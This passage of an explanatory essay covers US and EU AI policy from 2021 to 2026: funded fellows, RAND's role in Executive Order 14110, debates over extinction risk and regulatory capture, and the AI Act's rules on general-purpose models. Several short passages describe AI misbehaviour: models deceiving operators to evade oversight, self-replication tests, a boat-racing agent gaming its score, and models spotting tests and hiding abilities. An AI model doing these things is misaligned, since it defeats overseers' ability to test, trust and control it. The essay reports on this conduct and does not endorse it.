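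Technology companies were paying for congressional staff too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has long sent researchers to work in government, set up a programme of AI fellows in Congress. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's funds, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which drew on Politico. Most of the society's other technology programmes relied on federal money or scientific foundations. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described an earlier case, in which the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a large investor in AI, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office.

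Fellows also accounted for only a small part of what companies spent. Lazzaro noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the following year, although much of that lobbying had nothing to do with AI. The companies' chief executives could also meet the president. Safety advocates had few lobbyists and no product, so a fellow who could explain the technology to a busy senator was probably worth more to them than the same money would have been to Google.

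It is less clear what the fellows changed. Blumenthal's outline included a licence, but Altman had proposed one at Blumenthal's own hearing, so the idea need not have come from a fellow. The three senators working with Schumer also had fellows but did not endorse licensing. If Open Philanthropy wanted licensing, as Raji believed, it failed to win over three of the senators best placed to deliver it. The fellows may have had more effect on which experts got meetings and which worries staff took seriously, but those effects leave little evidence.

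### RAND's drafts

The evidence about RAND is stronger because it concerns a specific text, Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts for the order, especially for Section 4, on safety and security. Open Philanthropy had given RAND about $16 million that year for work on the risks of advanced AI. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022 and had earlier founded CSET, a Georgetown University centre that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Shortly before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND staff that their analyses had "informed" a "key executive action expected from the White House next week".

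RAND did not deny contributing to the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted its spokesman Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research the critical topics of the day and share the results. A spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order. Benjamin Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI whom Matheny had recruited from CSET in 2021, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

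The harshest account is a letter to RAND from Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released. Cruz wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The match is relevant evidence, although officials could simply have read Alstott's testimony. Cruz also argued that the order would protect established firms and help the government control speech, and he called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. That description is wrong, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic funds Open Philanthropy. Cruz also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023.

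RAND was one of several contributors to the order. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) credits Stanford's technology ethics fellows with helping to develop it. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who oversaw the work, told the Associated Press that Biden found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine.

### Inside Executive Order 14110

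Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It never mentions extinction. The nearest it comes is in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples:

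- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for users. This was sensible, because someone who stole the model might be able to remove them.

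The third example brought loss of control into federal policy, but its loose wording could describe either a model that deceives its operators, which safety advocates feared, or one that helps a person evade oversight. In practice, the duty to report depended on computing power, not on this clause. The threshold, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the general threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models.

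Companies that were developing such models, or intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or find dangerous uses for it. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and total power. The trigger was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at its peak, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

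10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 12 days. In practice it would take at least twice as long, but the government would know who was able to train a model of that size before anyone did.

Biden could impose these duties without Congress under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry towards national defence and demand information from companies. Advocates of light regulation considered this a misuse of emergency powers. The order used the act only to require information. Companies had to report their safety tests but did not have to run any, and the government gained no power to refuse a licence or stop a release. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government.

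Safety advocates' clearest contribution to the executive order was one item on the list of test results that companies had to report: "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Hardly anyone concerned mainly with bias or jobs was asking for it. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a safety group founded by its former researcher Paul Christiano, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and the testers found it ineffective at this. Altman suggested the same kind of test to the Senate in May, the seven companies promised it in July, and in October Biden required them to report the results.

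The reporting duties also resemble the pause letter's demand to track capable AI systems and large pools of computing power. RAND's drafts are a more direct explanation, but both the drafts and the letter came from people worried about catastrophe. The order covered watermarking, another of the letter's demands, through work on standards and guidance, but it left out liability and the pause itself. The overlap on watermarking is weak evidence of the letter's influence, since politicians had their own reasons to worry about fake videos before an election.

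The biological provisions reflected the concerns of several groups. Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity as well as AI safety, and Amodei had warned the Senate about biological attacks in July, but security officials had worried about engineered pathogens for decades. The order told agencies to require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. It also called for a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That rule was part of the contest with China and other cyber rivals, and built on an order that Donald Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office.

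Much of the rest of the order dealt with issues unrelated to catastrophe. Its provisions on discrimination in hiring, housing and health care addressed concerns of civil rights groups and critics focused on AI's present harms, while those on workplace surveillance and collective bargaining addressed concerns of unions. The industry got easier visas for AI specialists. The order called only for a consultation and a report on models whose weights anyone can download, the issue on which safety advocates and open-source developers disagreed most sharply.

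The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds similar tasks in an order he issued in 2026.

### The AI Safety Institute

Executive Order 14110 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency with a long record in measurement but little experience with frontier models, to write test guidelines. On 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that the agency would have a new AI Safety Institute. She was in Britain for an international summit on the dangers of advanced AI, where the British government was launching its own institute.

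Safety advocates had wanted a public body that could examine the most capable models, and Harris presented the institute in terms that critics focused on AI's present harms could support. She accepted that AI might threaten humanity's existence, but asked whether an old man losing his health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him". Cruz later objected that her definition of AI risk, which covered threats to individuals and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole, was so broad that it could justify almost any rule. The definition was broad, as he said, but the institute had no power to make rules.

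The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House economic staff. In April 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Christiano as head of AI safety, in charge of designing the government's tests. He had founded the group that tested GPT-4 for self-replication. Congress had not established the institute by statute, and the institute could examine an unreleased model only with the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic consented in August 2024.

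## The objections raised in 2023: speculation, distraction, regulatory capture and lost progress

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction. He told a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In the essay he denied that AI could turn on people, questioned the motives of those who asked for regulation, and described what society would lose by slowing down.

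Other critics that year agreed with some of his conclusions but with few of his political views. Gebru wanted AI companies to face more regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Hinton and Bengio were wrong about the danger. The three men had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

LeCun's case starts from how language models work. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun argued that errors must therefore accumulate. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot find its way back, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

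P = (1 − e)^n.

If a model had a 1% chance of error at each token, a 500-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time. LeCun argued that language models also lacked a working model of the physical world and could not really plan, and he concluded that they would not reach human intelligence however large they became. He told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one.

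He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Humans compete for status because they evolved as a social species, he argued, while a machine has only the objectives its engineers give it. He proposed "objective-driven" AI, which would plan its actions to reach a goal within constraints built into the design. Andreessen (2023) made a cruder version of the argument to a wider public. AI is code that people own and control, he wrote, and those who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis.

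Hinton doubted that the objectives engineers gave AI systems would stay within bounds. Like Bostrom, he thought a system pursuing almost any complicated goal would find it useful to gain more control. In May 2023 he said he now expected, without much confidence, that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years. He had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind because identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so thousands of copies can share what each has learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, in words.

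Bengio, who debated LeCun in Toronto that June, replied that nobody yet knew how to build constraints that a very capable system could not get around. Even a reliable method would not help if a developer left it out.

Some critics accept that a superintelligence might have hostile goals but expect people to stop it in time. Eric Schmidt asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off, and Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips. Swoboda, Uuk (of the Future of Life Institute) and colleagues reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that the useful opportunities to intervene come before such a machine exists, because afterwards it could earn money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. This reply relies on defining superintelligence as far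 better than humans at nearly everything, including persuasion, so it won't convince sceptics who doubt that anyone will build such a machine.

By 2026 the evidence had weakened LeCun's formula more than the rest of his case. The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but developers have since trained models to check their work and start again. OpenAI's agents needed many correct steps in a row to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, also describes a test that supports LeCun's case better. Researchers wrote 70 text games with hidden rules and objectives, which players had to work out by acting and watching what happened. At least one person solved each game at the first attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all the games in the easiest group but only a fifth of those in the hardest.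 Scores on such tests tend to go out of date within months, however, and a system does not need to learn like a person to do great damage.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical for reasons that do not depend on any such limit. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They disagree with Bengio mostly about whether companies and governments will keep control of a technology that is more profitable the less people supervise it.

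Surveys of AI researchers have not settled the matter. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the most quoted figure, 5%, to a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave that probability to human-level AI leading to outcomes such as extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran that survey, ran a larger one in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. They asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was again 5%. They asked others only about cases in which humans could not control the AI, and the median was 10%. The second question covers a subset of the outcomes in the first, so its probability should not be higher, and the wording evidently affects the answers a great deal. Only about 15% of the researchers they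 invited took part, and people who are skilled at training models are not necessarily skilled at forecasting.

The survey is better evidence of how common the worry is. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so a legislator could quote the survey to support either side.

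More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cautions that views on the likelihood of a loss of control vary widely, according to Inside Privacy. The report found that current systems were not yet capable of causing one but were improving in relevant areas. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, according to a summary of the report, and so might hide a dangerous ability from testers. This complicates Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, since a reassuring test result becomes harder to trust as models improve. The report makes no policy recommendations, leaving legislators to decide what to do about a danger that some competent researchers consider negligible and others consider more likely than a house fire.

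### Present harms and the competition for attention

Gebru questioned the credibility of people who praised AI's potential and then warned that it might end the world. At a human rights conference in June 2023, she called the warnings a diversion from the same people who had invested heavily in AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's research institute, made a related argument in *Scientific American*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, and argued that imagining software as an independent agent hides the people who build and sell it.

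The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, was more concerned with corporate power. It argued in its 2023 report that a few companies controlled the data, computing power and customers that AI depends on, and that the law should make companies show that their products do no harm. Safety advocates also want to put the burden of proof on developers. But the institute thought that a debate about future machines lets the companies present themselves as the only people able to control those machines.

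*Nature* took up the objection in an editorial that June, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors thought that such talk encouraged countries to race for AI and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion of regulation. Legislators listened to such arguments. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee in Britain called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe.

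Experiments can test part of this objection. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items about AI in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

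The table gives the estimated change in ratings among people who read about existential risks. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
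| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the numbers for immediate harm is negative, though all of them should be if the distraction hypothesis were right. That one narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051) and did not reappear in June. The effects on existential fears were also small. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

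A survey experiment cannot show how legislators divide their attention. Participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, whereas a committee that holds a hearing on extinction has one fewer for wrongful arrests. Participants also read a few headlines once and answered straight away, while a senator may hear from the same lobbyists for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the result leaves open how institutions set agendas, spend money and choose their experts. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

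The limited evidence about institutions also counts against a strong version of the objection. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about long-term risk, and Biden's order had long passages on discrimination and workers. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms* (Grunewald, 2023) looked at policy, internet searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations, and found no sign that interest in present harms had fallen. None of this shows how much more those organisations might have received if donors had never heard of superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there can be trade-offs, since cleaning biased training data, for example, would do little to prevent a loss of control.

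Extinction may hold the public's attention less well than other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have never produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. This gives safety advocates a reason to campaign about the harms that Gebru and Bender wanted them to notice, though the advocates would be doing so for their own purposes.

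### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen borrowed his best-known argument from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported American bans on the sale of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans removed their lawful competitors. As SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, Andreessen cast the sincere believers in AI catastrophe as Baptists and those who exploit the panic as bootleggers. By bootleggers he meant executives who would gain if a licence requirement kept out start-ups and open-source developers. He argued that the bootleggers usually win because they know what they want from the law and are present when officials write it.

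In October 2023 Ng said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a handful of companies in control of AI. LeCun and Andreessen had interests of their own, since LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away its models' weights and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups.

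The argument does not require anyone to be dishonest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that officials who know little about a fast-moving technology seek advice from those who know most, who tend to work for the dominant companies. Wealth and secrecy make the problem worse in AI.

The most prominent version of this objection came from the White House. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and, when the light comes on, finds "true creatures" rather than a pile of clothes. He recalled that in 2016 he and Amodei trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race because it could score more points by circling and crashing until the boat caught fire. He urged the public to force companies to share data about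 jobs, child safety and misaligned systems.

The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed California's SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's transparency rules to labels on food and medicine, and said thresholds would protect start-ups.

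Clark's speech gives Sacks some support, because Clark predicted a crisis, said that crises let policymakers justify bolder measures, and wanted ideas ready for that moment. But he asked for disclosure and did not propose licensing. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53 before it passed. If the law protected established companies from competition, OpenAI and Google would have had the same reason to support it.

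The thresholds offer a more direct test. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. This slightly overstates it, since a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has lighter duties under the law. Few small companies will train one, however. At the speed that the European Commission assumes in its own example, the 10^26 operations in the Californian definition take about 56 million hours on H100 chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the bill comes to

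5.6 × 10^7 hours × $2 ≈ $110 million,

before salaries, data and failed experiments. Publishing a safety protocol adds little to that. The objection has more force in Europe, where the threshold is ten times lower. A training run that crosses it would cost about $11 million on the same assumptions, which a well-funded start-up can pay, and the AI Act sets no minimum revenue for the duties that follow.

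*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence producing a policy against the public interest. This definition covers rules that are too weak as well as rules that shut out rivals. The paper draws on 17 interview sessions held in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. In most sessions, the experts feared that industry would win weak rules or none at all. Only three sessions touched on the use of regulation against competitors, and in one of them an economist said that such barriers made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional aide described a milder version, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that rivals must match them. This version fits Anthropic's support for SB 53 better than Sacks's account does.

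The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. One answer is also out of date. An expert at a think tank said AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet found a way to make money, but Kahn noted that by August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion.

Companies' private lobbying is perhaps the best evidence, and it mostly contradicts the bootlegger theory. Incumbents that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would presumably lobby for stricter rules than they support in public. Wei and colleagues report that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against any rules on general-purpose AI. The best-known case is OpenAI, which tried to soften the AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation. Even *A Framework for the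 Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. Its larger concern is that teachers, lawyers and doctors would use such a regulator to protect their jobs.

Companies can also benefit from alleging regulatory capture. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes firms that raise the alarm about capture to defeat regulation, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of statements by Andreessen and LeCun, among others. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* reports 27 patterns of corporate capture in news coverage of large AI events. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for fewer rules.

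The objection is strongest against licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023. A company that must wait for approval loses sales, and a small one may run out of money before it is approved. In August 2026 Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, warned against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits that would also help China. He was responding to a post by Amodei, who wrote that the effect of regulation depended on its contents and that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and favoured smaller ones. Kahn thought Sacks's comparison weakened his argument, because most people want the state to license drivers.

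### What delay would cost

Andreessen expected AI to give every child a patient tutor and every scientist and doctor a tireless assistant. If he is right, slowing AI down means that people die of diseases it would otherwise have helped to cure in time. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he called such deaths "a form of murder".

Many safety advocates expect the same benefits, so the dispute is largely about what a delay would buy. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent D deaths a year, that a rule delays it by T years, and that N people are alive. The delay costs D × T lives. If the rule also lowers the probability of extinction by r, it saves r × N lives on average, and the two are equal when

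r = (D × T) ÷ N.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for would lead to 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one chance in 2,700. If regulation instead held AI back for 30 years, the number of deaths would be 180 million, and regulation would have to lower the risk by more than 2.2 percentage points. That is nearly half of the 5% risk that the median researcher in Grace's survey estimated.

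The most important premise is how much a given rule would lower the risk, which is separate from how large the risk is. LeCun thinks the risk is negligible, so in his view no rule can lower it much. Someone who accepts the 5% figure might still oppose a pause, because developers could resume where they stopped or because less careful developers abroad would carry on. Bengio's side is relying on the extra time to produce better safety methods, which nobody can guarantee.

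The length of the delay depends on the type of rule and on whether governments ever relax it. A duty to publish safety protocols delays almost nothing, so Andreessen's argument hardly applies to SB 53. Opponents reply that rules expand over time, and many point to nuclear power, where strict regulation outlasted the fears that produced it. Clark uses the same example to argue for modest transparency rules now, because he thinks governments that wait for an accident before acting will overreact.

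The benefits are as speculative as the dangers. In an analysis that Clark discusses, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas assumed as its baseline that AI would add only a fraction of a percentage point to GDP, and treated both the end of scarcity and human extinction as less likely alternatives. If the baseline is right, a short delay would forgo little benefit. Amodei admitted in August 2026 that AI companies had not yet kept their big promises to benefit the world.

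The calculation also counts only people alive today. Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives weight to everyone who might live in the future, and on that view even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies a long wait. A patient with an incurable disease may reasonably disagree. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones found that the risk worth taking for faster growth depends heavily on how much people still gain from extra income once they are rich. He also found that they should accept considerably more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well.

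## Brussels, 2021 to 2024: how the most capable models entered the AI Act

The European Union had been working on an AI law for two years when Andreessen published his essay. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It would have banned a few uses, including social scoring, and imposed heavy obligations on "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, although OpenAI had offered customers access to GPT-3 since 2020.

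Under the proposal, a system's level of risk depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider had in mind. A company selling hiring software would have to document how the software worked, check its data and arrange for human oversight. It was unclear what the proposal required of a company that sold a model able to write any kind of text if an employer then built hiring software on it.

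### Slovenia's exclusion and France's reversal

National governments take six-month turns at the Council's presidency, and the country holding it drafts the compromises. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia proposed an article to exclude general-purpose AI systems from the Act's scope. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of an EU law. According to the recital, a general-purpose system had no intended purpose in the legal sense, so selling one would not in itself trigger any duty. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* explains that the same draft also narrowed the definition of AI to leave out traditional software, so companies that made such software stood to gain too.

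The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, had published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) that August. In March 2022 it put general-purpose systems first in its *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). In a May paper quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), it argued that such systems are software and can spread to new fields much faster than the EU can pass laws. The institute wanted the Act to cover them by default, so that their creators would share responsibility for safety with the European companies that built on them. The Future of Life Institute (2022) also repeated a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that leaving these systems out could itself stifle innovation by shifting the burden to other companies.

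This argument was about supply chains, so an economics ministry could agree with it without taking any view on extinction or superintelligence, even though it came from an organisation known for its fear of catastrophe.

On 13 May 2022 France, which had taken over the Council presidency, proposed deleting Slovenia's article. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) describes the replacement, which gave some of the high-risk duties to providers of general-purpose systems that others might use for high-risk purposes. The French presidency of the Council (2022) justified this as "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", which is close to the institute's own argument. The similarity suggests that the institute may have influenced the proposal but does not prove it, since France had its own reasons to want American providers to carry part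 of the burden. Mistral, the French company that later campaigned against such duties, did not yet exist.

Politico reported, according to NEWS.am, that the institute had influenced some of the Act's most controversial elements, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Most of Politico's sources agreed that the institute was effective, though some worried that it drew attention to unlikely threats.

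### ChatGPT, Parliament and OpenAI's white paper

The governments settled their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They kept general-purpose systems in the law but left the Commission to adjust the requirements later, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). General-purpose AI was therefore already in the draft before most politicians had heard of ChatGPT. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, links the final rules on models to the rapid spread of generative AI. That spread made the most difference in Parliament, which was still writing its position.

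The pause letter also had an effect there. On 17 April 2023 twelve members working on the Act, including lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but promised rules for very powerful AI and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a summit. The reply is better evidence of the letter's influence than anything in Biden's executive order, because the legislators named the letter.

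Critics focused on AI's present harms also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. Gebru and Alex Hanna helped lead a policy brief with more than 50 signatories, presented in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. Weeks earlier, Gebru had criticised the pause letter for ignoring the harm AI was already doing, but she and the letter's organisers both wanted general-purpose AI included, for different reasons.

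The companies tried to keep general-purpose systems out of the high-risk class. Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a high-risk use, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on Commission documents. OpenAI's staff first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and the company sent officials a seven-page white paper that September. In it, OpenAI accepted that customers could put GPT-3 to high-risk uses but denied that the model was high-risk "by itself". OpenAI also opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. This objection had some merit, since the amendment could have covered a chatbot that wrote birthday poems.

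Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, did not include the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, told Perrigo. Parliament instead created a category of "foundation models", whose providers would have to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI said it supported the new category. It had avoided the strictest duties, but Parliament had still accepted that makers of general-purpose models should have duties of their own.

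Most of the lobbying that Perrigo documented took place before May 2023. Early that month, Altman asked the Senate to create a licensing agency, but later in May he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

### Von der Leyen quotes the statement on extinction

On 13 September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority in her annual State of the Union address to Parliament. Six years earlier Parliament's legal affairs committee had cut "the survival of the species" from Mady Delvaux's report on robotics.

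There is little sign that the speech changed the Act. Von der Leyen praised the Act as a blueprint for the world and asked legislators to adopt it quickly. Her new proposals were separate from it: an international panel of experts modelled on the UN's climate panel, access to European supercomputers for start-ups, and voluntary commitments by companies until the law applied. Parliament had already voted for duties on foundation models three months earlier. The compromise that the Council's presidency circulated on 28 November, eleven weeks after the speech, did not mention loss of control or self-replication, though it had few recitals where either could have appeared. The speech may have encouraged the Commission's drafters, but nothing public shows that it did.

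### The three-country paper

By October 2023, Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, were converging on a tiered approach with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, Germany, France and Italy turned against it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought the reversal could jeopardise the entire Act. Parliament's representatives left one meeting early because they saw nothing more to discuss.

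The three governments then set out their alternative in a joint "non-paper", an informal document for negotiators. They wanted codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Signing would be voluntary, but the codes would bind companies that signed, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the governments opposed any statutory rules on these models because they did not want to introduce "untested norms".

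Their main argument, which TechInformed quotes, was that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. The Commission had reasoned the same way in 2021. The same model can help a novelist or screen job applicants, and often only the company deploying it knows which. In 2023, no one had a settled method for measuring whether a model was dangerous. If the method chosen proved poor, companies could revise a code more easily than legislators could change a statute.

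Safety advocates argued that a model that deceived its operators or escaped their control would be dangerous whatever anyone had bought it for. A small company that rents access to a model cannot inspect its weights or retrain it, so it cannot correct a fault that the developer left in. On competitiveness, Brakel and Uuk (2023) had argued in July, in *FLI Position Paper*, that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would determine the fate of European AI development.

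### Mistral, Cédric O and Aleph Alpha

France and Germany each had a young company that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind had founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the Act should remain a product safety law and that a foundation model was closer to a programming language than to a product.

Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a shareholder in Mistral and advised it. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness. He and Mensch also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. Mistral therefore had access to the government, though the government may have shared its view anyway.

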